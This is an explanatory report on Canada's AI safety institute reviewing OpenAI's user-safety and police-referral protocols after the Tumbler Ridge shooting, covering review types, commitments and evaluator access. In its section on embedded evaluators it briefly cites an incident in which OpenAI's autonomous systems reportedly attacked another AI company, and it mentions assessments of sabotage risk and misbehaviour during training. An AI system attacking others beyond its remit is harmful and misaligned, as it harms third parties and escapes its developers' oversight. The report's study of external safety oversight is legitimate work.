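# Government review of AI developers' safety protocols by a national AI safety institute: what it can and cannot establish

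## What is a national AI safety institute, and what is it reviewing?

A national AI safety institute is a government body that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, tests AI models and shares its findings with ministers, companies and the public. Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan and several other countries have founded one. They deal mainly with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Canada's institute has no legal power over those companies and depends on their cooperation.

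A mass shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had held a ChatGPT account that its maker, OpenAI, had banned months earlier without telling the police. In spring 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, gave the institute a new kind of task when he asked it to examine OpenAI's safety protocols, meaning the company's written rules and procedures for finding, judging and acting on danger from its models or their users. By 10 April, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026), Solomon said the institute had access to all of the protocols and was working on a report. How much the public can learn from such a report depends largely on what kind of body is writing it and what "protocols" means, and neither is obvious from the announcement.

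### Why governments founded the institutes

The institutes date from the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there issued the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the dangers of frontier AI. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing from the federal industry department for its minister to use in Parliament, highlights three of those dangers: disinformation campaigns, computer security breaches and the development of biological weapons. The reason it gives for setting up an institute is that nobody fully understands what AI systems can do, their abilities keep changing, and a government has to understand the risks before it can act on them.

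Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the summit. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, several countries and the European Union agreed to link such bodies in an international network, which first met in San Francisco that November and now covers ten jurisdictions. Tech Policy Press' *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* summarised the network's mission statement as centred on research, testing, guidance and inclusion, a list that does not include enforcement. Before the Canadian launch, Sarah Rosa observed in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?* that the British institute avoided regulation, and that neither it nor the American institute was likely to gain enforcement powers because neither country had passed a national AI law to enforce. The EU had passed one, and it put its safety unit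 inside the AI Office, which enforces that law.

### Canada's institute

The Canadian government promised an institute in its April 2024 budget and opened it on 12 November 2024. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) put the initial budget at $50 million (Canadian) over five years, or about $10 million a year. That total is roughly 2 per cent of the government's $2.4 billion AI package, most of which went to computing power.

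The institute is mainly a small office within Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, that directs other people's research. Its staff set the research agenda and handle relations with foreign partners. The research has two streams. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, manages grants to academics who propose their own projects, while the National Research Council, the federal government's science agency, carries out projects that the government chooses. In its 2025 briefing note, the department counted thirteen projects in the government stream, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robotics, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks for testing models. By then, the institute had also tested models jointly with foreign counterparts, arranged a $1 million partnership with Britain's institute on alignment research (how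 to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), and signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian AI company.

The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, launched in June 2026, set aside another $50 million for the institute to track emerging risks, advance technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models". Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), dated four days after the launch, confirms that this money is in addition to the first sum. The note refers instead to "transparency evaluations", which suggests testing how open companies are rather than being open about the tests, but the difference is probably a slip. Under either wording, the new money pays for work on models.

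The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute says on its website that its goal is to advance the science of AI safety so that governments can understand and act on the risks. It lists its activities as research, joint testing with other countries' institutes, and guidance for developers, users and the public. In July 2026, for example, it published advice on what information AI testers should share about their results. The list includes no power to demand documents, enter buildings, question employees or impose fines. Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* states that the institute has no regulatory authority because its role is to fund research and inform policy. An analyst at the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, classified the institute under "advisory bodies, offices or processes" in *Canadian AI Safety Institute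 (CAISI Canada)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies.

When the government launched the institute, it also had a bill before Parliament, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Rosa had suggested that such a law might one day let the institute compel access to models or block unsafe releases. The 2026 briefing note's list of statutes that already apply to AI in Canada includes privacy, copyright, criminal and food-and-drug law, but not the AI bill.

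CAISI is the acronym for both the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the name the US government gave its own AI Safety Institute in 2025. The US centre also tests models under agreements with developers, so a headline about "CAISI" and OpenAI could be about either. "Canada's institute" and "the US centre" are clearer labels.

### Two things called safety protocols

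Frontier developers keep two quite different sets of rules under the heading of safety, and the minister's word "protocols" covers both.

One set of protocols concerns models. A developer's safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a published policy on which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Its core is a list of capability thresholds. Before releasing a new model, the developer tests what it could do in anybody's hands, such as whether it could give a novice real help with a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. If the results cross a threshold, the framework calls for stronger safeguards, or for holding the model back until they exist.

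The other set of rules covers how the company's software and staff identify users who may be dangerous, who reviews their conversations, when to close an account and when to call the police. The part about the police is called the referral protocol.

The two sets of protocols overlap mainly in the model's refusals, because a model that declines to help plan an attack is both a safer model and a check on a dangerous user. Retraining a model, for example, doesn't change the developer's rule about when to call the police, so a developer could have an exemplary safety framework and a poor referral protocol, or the reverse. This distinction matters for the Canadian review because the institute's published work is nearly all about models, while the event that prompted the review raised a question about users.

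### What happens to a flagged conversation

OpenAI has described its rules for users in some detail, chiefly in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). Suppose a user spends an evening asking ChatGPT about past shootings and then begins to describe a grievance against people at a former workplace.

The model responds first, and OpenAI trains it to refuse instructions, tactics or planning that could enable violence while still answering neutral questions about history or the news. Automated systems also scan the user's messages, the model's replies and any uploads, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. These systems include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "threat"), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material. When they flag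 something, the usual result is only a warning or a blocked reply. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI announced two more automatic measures. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

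If the systems flag the conversation or the account, trained staff read the flagged passage, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time, because software can flag a worrying phrase that is only part of a novel the user is writing. The staff can dismiss the flag as low risk, find a breach of the rules, or send the case for closer review.

For a serious breach, the company closes the account. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Most cases, including most bans for violence, go no further than the company and the user.

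Staff investigate a smaller group of cases, those with signs of serious real-world harm, in more depth and rate the overall risk against what OpenAI calls "structured criteria". Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. If the conversations point to an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies law enforcement.

The path has at least two thresholds, one for closing an account and a higher one for calling the police. The account at the centre of the Canadian affair met only the lower one. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote to the minister that the company's software had detected the account in June 2025, and that staff had reviewed and banned it but had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" then required for a referral. OpenAI has since loosened the test, so staff can treat a risk as imminent even if the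 user has not specified a target, a means and a time.

OpenAI refers few cases to the police. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, in a service that O'Leary describes as having hundreds of millions of users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the figure is hard to interpret by itself because the company gave no breakdown by country, no count of arrests and no earlier quarter for comparison. Rijo also relays press accounts of a Brazilian case in which OpenAI gave the FBI information about a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son, and the FBI forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

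All of this is OpenAI's own description of its procedure. The company has published the stages and the general test for a referral, but the April post omits details a reviewer would want: the structured criteria, the number of staff who apply them, the time a case spends at each stage and the share of cases that move on to the next.

### Five ways of examining a company

A review, an audit and an investigation differ in what is examined and in what right the examiner has to see it, though politicians and journalists use the words almost interchangeably. Usage also varies between fields, but the following distinctions are workable.

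| Examination | What it examines | By what right | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol review | Written rules and procedures, sometimes with tests or records added | The company's agreement, unless a law provides more | Whether the rules would serve their purpose if staff followed them; more if the company adds records |
| Model evaluation | A model's behaviour under test | Agreement, or ordinary public access once the model is on sale | What the model did in the conditions tested |
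| Audit | Records of past practice, measured against a stated standard | Contract or statute | Whether practice met the standard over a stated period |
| Inspection | Premises, systems and files that officials select | Statute | Whether the company was complying with its legal duties when officials looked |
| Investigation | A particular event or suspected breach | Usually police or regulatory powers; agreement for an informal inquiry | What happened, who knew, and whether anyone broke a rule |

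If OpenAI banned an account and nobody reported it to the police, a protocol review would assess whether the referral criteria were sensible, including whether a careful employee applying them would have reported a case like this one. A model evaluation would put similar messages to ChatGPT and record the answers. It could show whether the model helps with planning an attack, but not what OpenAI's staff do next, since they make that decision outside the model. An auditor might check whether staff had applied the criteria to a sample of the accounts that OpenAI banned for violence in one quarter. An inspector could do much the same, but the inspector would pick the files and the company would face a penalty for withholding them. An investigator would try to establish who read the conversation from the one unreported account, what they concluded and why.

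Close access to a developer does not always come with legal power over it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations would examine the alignment of the company's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The terms provide for a secure on-site workspace and discussions with employees, which is closer access than many inspectors get, but that access depends on an agreement with OpenAI. Officials at the EU's AI Office may never work inside a developer's building, but Rosa expected them to be able to require documents on training and testing, and to restrict or withdraw a model that posed a serious risk.

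The Canadian review, as Solomon has described it, is a protocol review conducted with the company's consent. It also lacks a legal standard to measure the company against, which an auditor or inspector would normally start from. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, notes that no clear legal framework requires AI companies to alert the authorities when their systems detect potentially dangerous behaviour, so the companies decide for themselves. The institute can compare OpenAI's rules with the company's own stated aims, with other developers' rules, or with its own view of good practice. It cannot find that OpenAI broke a legal duty to report, because Canadian law had not clearly imposed one.

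## How did Canada's institute come to review OpenAI's protocols?

The review goes back to June 2025, when OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, eight months before the shooting. Van Rootselaar was 18 at the time of the attack. O'Leary later told the government that the staff who reviewed the account had to decide whether to refer it to the police as well as whether to ban it, and that they chose only the ban. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, the company banned the account for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities", and the messages included references to gun violence.

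OpenAI's staff seem to have disagreed about whether to alert the police. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that some of the safety staff wanted to do so and that the company decided against it. O'Leary mentioned no disagreement, only that the company had not seen planning that met its threshold. Both accounts can be true. If staff disagreed over whether the messages met the threshold, the threshold may have been too vague. If they agreed that the messages fell short and some still wanted to call the police, those employees were objecting to the threshold itself.

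On 10 February 2026, the shooter killed a parent and an 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and wounded dozens of others before dying by suicide. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second ChatGPT account that its system for detecting returning banned users had missed. The company gave the police that account and the activity on the first one. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, gave OpenAI some credit for coming forward but called its earlier silence a "colossal, horrific mistake".

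### From the summons to the call with Altman

Solomon told senators that the government summoned OpenAI within 48 hours of the Wall Street Journal breaking the news of the ban. Osman (2026), in *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, reported on 23 February that Solomon wanted the company to explain its safety protocols and its threshold for escalating threats. Solomon and the ministers of justice, public safety, and culture met OpenAI's representatives the next day.

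Solomon had expected to hear details of the thresholds and protocols at the meeting, according to Unpublished's *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*, and he also wanted new measures. Afterwards he complained that "no substantial new safety measures were presented", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). The ministers gave OpenAI a chance to come back with a plan before they considered legislation.

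In a letter on 26 February, O'Leary listed commitments and admitted that OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police if it found the same account today. Solomon replied the next day that the company had not supplied "a detailed plan for how these commitments will be implemented in practice". In Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026), he said he still wanted to know how human reviewers make their decisions, how they apply the escalation thresholds, and how the company balances privacy against public safety. These questions concern the conduct of OpenAI's staff rather than the abilities of its models.

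Some critics thought asking more questions was the wrong response. Eby called the commitments "cold comfort for the people of Tumbler Ridge" and asked for a national reporting threshold, with consequences for companies that ignored it. A member of the federal government's online-safety advisory group told The Logic that regulation was needed "to ensure compliance, not to incentivize it". But Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa professor, told BetaKit that low mandatory reporting thresholds could harm privacy, and that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them. The technology commentator Amber Mac rejected the comparison because chatbots, unlike email services, are designed to be agreeable and persuasive.

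Solomon kept legislation as an option and held a video call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 4 March. In a statement afterwards, he announced further commitments and said he would ask Canada's institute to examine the company.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made eleven commitments in the letter and on the call. The table shows whether each has a deadline, a result an outsider could measure, and a named recipient to whom OpenAI owes that result. The RCMP is the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force.

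| Commitment | Where made | Deadline | Measurable result | Named recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the referral criteria with the Canadian government and experts | Letter | None | No: nothing defines "stronger" | The government and unnamed experts, as partners |
| Be transparent about reports to law enforcement | Letter | None | No: form and content left open | None |
| Set up direct contact with Canadian police | Letter and call | None | Yes: the contact exists or it does not | Canadian police; after the call, the RCMP |
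| Direct users in distress to local support | Letter and call | None | Partly: outsiders can test ChatGPT's replies, but there is no target | None |
| Get better at detecting banned users who return, with priority for the most dangerous | Letter | None | No: no detection rate or target | None |
| Reassess the thresholds in its automated detection systems | Letter | None: "periodically" | Partly: an assessment takes place or it does not | None |
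| Consult governments, other companies and local groups | Letter | Loose: "in the months ahead" | No | Federal and provincial governments, among others |
| Apply the new standards to cases it had already flagged, and report any it had missed | Call | None for the review; "promptly" for the reports | Yes: the cases can be counted | RCMP |
| Assess how to include Canadian privacy, mental health and law enforcement experts in high-risk cases | Call | None | Partly: the promise covers the assessment, not the inclusion | None |
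| Provide a full report on new systems for identifying high-risk offenders and repeat violators | Call | None | Yes: the report arrives or it does not | The government, by implication |
| Let Canadian experts into its safety office | Call | None | Partly: access can be confirmed, but its extent is undefined | Unnamed experts |

O'Leary also promised to keep cooperating with the police investigation and offered to help the government bring industry together to develop best practices on referrals, including for young users.

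None of the eleven commitments has a date, partly because OpenAI wrote the letter two days after a bad meeting and the call came six days later. But without dates, no one can say that a commitment is overdue, and Solomon's complaint about the letter applies almost as well to the list he announced himself. The commitment on transparency is worded loosely enough that OpenAI's later quarterly total of police referrals arguably satisfies it, even without a figure for Canada.

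BetaKit noted that the commitments from the call closely resembled those in the letter. That is true of police contact and local support, but the commitment to re-examine old cases was new, and it may be the most useful. O'Leary dated the change in OpenAI's referral criteria to "several months" before the letter, which was probably before the shooting. If so, OpenAI had already loosened its criteria while one of its closed cases involved an account that would have met them. Reviewing those cases again might have led OpenAI to refer the account to the police in time. The letter does not indicate that the company did so.

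Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reported that the request covered every message flagged in the past year. It is less clear how firmly OpenAI agreed to it. Minister Solomon said that Altman had told him on a private call that the work was already under way. OpenAI would not comment to Osman, and the spokesperson who answered BetaKit talked about stronger referral criteria and local context but did not confirm the re-examination.

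Accounts of the promise about outside experts also differ. Ernst's *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon* quotes at length a statement that OpenAI had committed to "assess how they would include" Canadian experts in reviewing high-risk cases. A company could keep that promise and still decide not to include them. CBC News' *OpenAI CEO expressed 'horror and responsibility' over ChatGPT's ties to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reported a firmer version the same day, in which Solomon said Altman had agreed to let Canadian experts into the safety office to help evaluate future threats. When Solomon appeared before the Senate on 14 April, he described a demand that OpenAI involve Canadian mental health and legal experts when it escalates a case. The table lists the first two versions separately because they may be two promises or one promise described twice.

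The institute's own access is even harder to find among the commitments. In the statement that Ernst quoted, Solomon listed what Altman had agreed to do and, separately, what Solomon himself would ask of the institute. He did not say that Altman had agreed to give it any particular document, system or record. Six weeks later he told the Senate that he had made "five important requests" of OpenAI, including that the institute get "a very close look at their safety protocols". That doesn't show that OpenAI agreed, and the terms of access seem to have been left for later.

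### One task, several descriptions

Solomon and the journalists who covered him described the institute's job in at least five ways between March and the end of April. Each version of the job would require different material from OpenAI and support different conclusions.

On 4 March he said the institute would "examine OpenAI's model and provide expert technical advice to my office". Read literally, that is a model evaluation, which the institute's researchers know how to do and could begin without OpenAI's help. It would not examine the staff's decision of June 2025.

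BetaKit instead took the same statement as a request for the institute to examine the report OpenAI had promised on its new systems for finding high-risk offenders and repeat violators. This would be the narrowest review. OpenAI would write the report knowing the institute would read it, choose what to include, and describe systems it was still developing. The institute could say whether the plans were sensible and perhaps what was missing.

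In Osman's account of 5 March, the task was to assess OpenAI's "new safety protocols". That is closer to the referral decision, but "new" limits the task to the rules OpenAI adopted after the ban. With only the current rules, a reviewer can judge how a similar user account would be handled today. To judge whether staff applied the rules properly in June 2025, the reviewer would need the version then in force and the record of the case.

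Solomon made the broadest claim on 10 April, when he said at a Liberal Party convention in Montreal that the institute had access to all of the "protocols". If he meant "all" literally, the institute had the older and current versions of OpenAI's rules about both dangerous models and dangerous users. Even a complete set of rules would not contain the case file, the conversations or the messages in which staff reportedly argued about the police. OpenAI had not shared the contents of the conversations with the Canadian government when BetaKit reported on the March call.

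Four days later, in the hearing published as the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Solomon told one senator that the institute was looking at OpenAI's "safety protocols" and another that it would "look closely at their systems". Those systems would include the classifiers that scan messages and the software that tries to recognise a banned user behind a new account. He told senators that "these companies" handle 2.5 billion messages a day, so most of the sorting has to be automatic. The institute can't tell from a written description of a classifier how many real threats it misses. It would need OpenAI's test results or a way to run tests itself, and either would require access to material that the company has commercial and security reasons to guard.

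The descriptions most likely vary because they were worded loosely. A minister answering questions at a party convention doesn't choose words as carefully as someone drafting terms of reference, and "protocols" is a convenient word for whatever a company does about safety. But somebody had to choose among these descriptions before the work could begin. If the minister's office had not done so in writing, the institute and OpenAI would have to negotiate the choice, and the company would have good reason to prefer a narrow version.

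Solomon was also inconsistent about the review's purpose. In March he wanted technical advice for his office. At the convention he promised that "we will get accountability". In the Senate he said the institute would report back to him "so we can decide what type of regulation would be best suited". A confidential memo could serve well as advice and as background for a new law, but it would provide much less accountability, because the public and the families could not read it or check whether OpenAI had acted on it.

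### Where the review stands

Solomon withdrew the claim about full access less than three weeks after making it. On 30 April, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* (2026), he said the institute was still in the process of gaining access. It was working on "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get", and the talks involved sensitive information about algorithms. When reporters asked how far along the process was, he said they were "probably a little beyond negotiating the info" and the engagement was well under way.

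The later statement deserves more weight because it is more specific and less flattering to the government, and because Solomon was answering a direct question about progress. It also changes how his earlier remarks should be read. On 10 April the institute may have had some of the protocols, or a promise of them, but it did not yet have an agreed list of what it would receive, so the report it was "working on" can't have been far advanced.

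He said on the same day that the government still did not understand "the black box of their enforcement threshold", more than two months after he had first asked OpenAI about it. That phrase is probably the best short description of what the review ought to explain. He said the government had to "first see what's in there before we can regulate", adding that hard cases make bad laws. The argument is reasonable, since a rule about reporting users to the police could do damage if the government wrote it without knowing how companies make those decisions now. But waiting for the answer also gave OpenAI some influence over the timetable, because the company controlled how quickly the government could get that information.

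There is less on the public record after April. In a briefing note prepared for Solomon on 8 June, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada described the institute's research streams and new funding but did not mention a review of OpenAI. The omission doesn't show much, because the note was about Canada's competitive position in AI. The department did write that the government would introduce online safety legislation covering "AI-enabled harms". In late April ministers had not decided whether their promised online harms bill would apply to chatbots, so the government's thinking on legislation had probably progressed by June, whether or not the institute's advice contributed.

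Searches on 6 December 2026 found no published report by the institute on OpenAI, and the latest account they found of the review's progress was the one from 30 April. No terms of reference, access agreement or internal records appear to be public either. The institute may have advised Solomon privately, as he first asked it to. It may still be working, or the negotiations may have stalled. An outsider cannot tell which, and the government set no public deadline for the review.

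The institute does not seem to have published a comparable review of another company. *Minister to grill more AI companies over safety protocols* (Osman, 2026) reported in February that Solomon planned to meet other AI companies operating in Canada to make sure they had a "consistent and clear approach" to escalation. On 14 April he told the Senate that he had met the leadership of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that morning. They had discussed how the company escalates cases, its safety protocols, and Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic was then keeping from public release because of its skill at finding security flaws. He said the institute was taking part in the conversations, but he did not say that it was examining Anthropic's protocols. Without other developers' rules, the institute would find it hard to judge whether OpenAI's threshold for calling the police was unusually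 high or normal for the industry.

Others are investigating the shooting itself. The RCMP had an open investigation when BetaKit reported on the March call. On 3 March, British Columbia's chief coroner announced an inquest that will consider the role of AI, and the province's attorney general said she hoped OpenAI would take part and share what it knew, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). Families of the victims have sued the company in California, and by July the province was preparing its own lawsuit, according to AFP's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026).

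In September 2026, Mark Follman, a journalist at the American magazine Mother Jones, gave the first public description of the conversations in both accounts, after reviewing large parts of the shooter's chat history. He told Vennavally-Rao that OpenAI had declined to answer any of his questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

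## What information can an institute obtain without legal powers?

An institute without legal powers can obtain almost anything a company holds, provided the company agrees. Developers have let outside evaluators read unpublished documents, question employees, use models with their safeguards switched off and work in developers' offices. Nearly all of that work concerned models. A review of OpenAI's rules for reporting users to the police would need the same kinds of access but use them differently.

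### Eight levels of access

Without needing anyone's permission, an institute can start by reading public documents, such as OpenAI's April post on how it handles flagged conversations. But the company decides what to publish, how precisely to word it and when to change it.

Confidential documents fill some of the gaps. In the Canadian case, the most useful would be the "structured criteria" that OpenAI's staff use to rate risk, both the current version and any version that existed in June 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has worked with material of this kind. For an updated review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had a draft of an internal review and a version of the report that included five passages Anthropic had cut from the public text. The full text also helps an evaluator judge the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report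 on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, its criteria included the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the company's reasons for them. But the company still chooses which documents to share, and a reviewer can't easily tell what it left out.

The reviewer can pursue those omissions by asking the company questions. Anthropic answered more than two dozen for METR's review. A written answer also commits the company to a specific statement, which later evidence may contradict. However, the company controls the wording and can decline to answer. Two months after Solomon first asked about OpenAI's thresholds, he still had no clear answer.

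Once a model is on sale, an institute needs no special permission for ordinary use. It could send the kind of messages an attacker might write and record the replies. It would see what any customer sees, perhaps including a warning or a closed account, but none of the staff's work behind it. The company can change the model between tests, and before release it decides who may use the model at all.

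Some developers also let evaluators use a model with safeguards removed, which separates what the model can do from what the safeguards prevent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave the UK AI Security Institute to test its defences against biological misuse, including "helpful-only" models, which lack certain guardrails, unreleased prototypes of safeguards, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. In June 2026, METR had similar access to GPT-5.6 Sol, with a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). The developer has to build or configure these versions, so it also decides which ones exist and for how long.

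OpenAI switched off its account bans for the British testers, which made their work more efficient. But to learn how OpenAI treats a dangerous user, Canada's institute would need detection and banning left on, and it would need the company to disclose what its software and staff did with each test account.

Internal records and logs show what a company did, whereas a protocol shows only what it intended to do. For the Canadian review, the obvious record to request is the file on the account that OpenAI banned in June 2025, followed by files on other accounts it banned for violence. If OpenAI chooses ten cases, the institute learns only how the company handles cases it is willing to show. If the institute draws ten at random from a complete list, it learns something about the rest, but it still has to trust that the list is complete. OpenAI would also have good privacy reasons to remove names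 or withhold some conversations.

Staff interviews can reveal disagreements that no policy document records, such as the reported argument among OpenAI's employees over whether to alert the police. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR interviewed key employees and also used internal materials and written answers. A company usually controls who takes part, and it can discourage candour without forbidding it. After OpenAI fired them from its safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and unsure what contact with outside experts the company permitted. Employees in that position may give an interviewer cautious answers even when they have permission to talk.

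The deepest level of access is a standing presence inside the company. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late for dangers that arise during training or internal use. Its example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked another AI company. Apollo also points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on its model, which is certainly true of a referral protocol. Someone working inside the company can notice problems that outsiders would not know to ask about. The company still sets the limits of this access and can usually end it.

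### How companies and governments agree on access

Governments and AI companies often record what they intend to do together in a memorandum of understanding, which usually has no legal force. Canada has one with Cohere, but it may not be a good model for the OpenAI review. BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* described the August 2025 memorandum as non-binding and mainly about bringing the company's tools into the public service and helping Canada sell AI abroad. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada cites a memorandum with Cohere as an example of partnerships on safety research and testing. Cohere had announced an earlier partnership with the government that did include research with the institute, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*, so the department may have had both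 arrangements in mind. The Canadian government does not appear to have published the memorandum's text, so it is unclear whether Cohere must give the institute any particular model or document.

In their published memorandum, the UK government and Cohere agree that their joint work "may include exploring research collaborations" with the UK AI Security Institute. Cohere could comply without giving the institute anything. By contrast, they agree that Cohere "will" provide its latest models to research fellows working on social problems.

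OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further with the US and British institutes. In August 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US centre's parent agency, announced agreements with both companies covering access to major new models before and after release and joint research on their risks. Both companies have also given the British institute models to test before release. OpenAI's 2025 account describes this work in the most detail. The US centre tests what OpenAI's models can do in areas relevant to national security, such as hacking and chemical or biological weapons, and it had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The British institute's work on biological safeguards began in May 2025 and continued through two releases that summer, with meetings roughly every week.

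The public knows a fair amount about the scope of the agreements but much less about their other terms. OpenAI calls both agreements voluntary, but the two companies and two governments don't seem to have published how long the agreements last, which material the institutes must keep secret, or what happens to that material if a company withdraws. Outsiders can't tell whether the British institute could publish a damaging finding if OpenAI objected.

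Such terms can be restrictive. For its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers could at least take it into account.

Solomon's officials were presumably negotiating the same points in April. Access to old material is probably the hardest to settle, since the June 2025 rules and the case file could expose OpenAI to criticism and help the families' lawsuit.

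### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported in October that a METR team had started work. Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but it can let outsiders see that information and publish their conclusions.

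In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models). The table compares three of the arrangements. Anthropic's terms come from Sizov (2026), a Ukrainian account of the announcement. Apollo's come mostly from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes them at length, and Transluce's come from its own *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

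| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documentation |
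| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Transluce's announcement gives no specific terms |
| Veto over publication | None | OpenAI cannot demand cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce has editorial control but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
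| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Openness about limits | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions | Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined |

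In its separate assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI's version falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.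 OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By early December, Nightingale's researchers were warning that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Anthropic's terms are more generous, but the company can still remove most of an evaluator's evidence before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how far AI is speeding up the company's research, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That right was much broader than the categories announced in October, perhaps because the work had started in August. METR could freely share its highest-level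 conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers learned the conclusion and that evidence had been redacted, but had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

Companies can also ask for publication to be delayed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include a chance to fix problems before publication, and under the November agreements OpenAI can request a delay. A delay is sensible for a security flaw, because an early report could show attackers how to exploit it. But reporting that a referral threshold is too high gives an attacker much less, and delaying that report keeps the public from pressing for a change.

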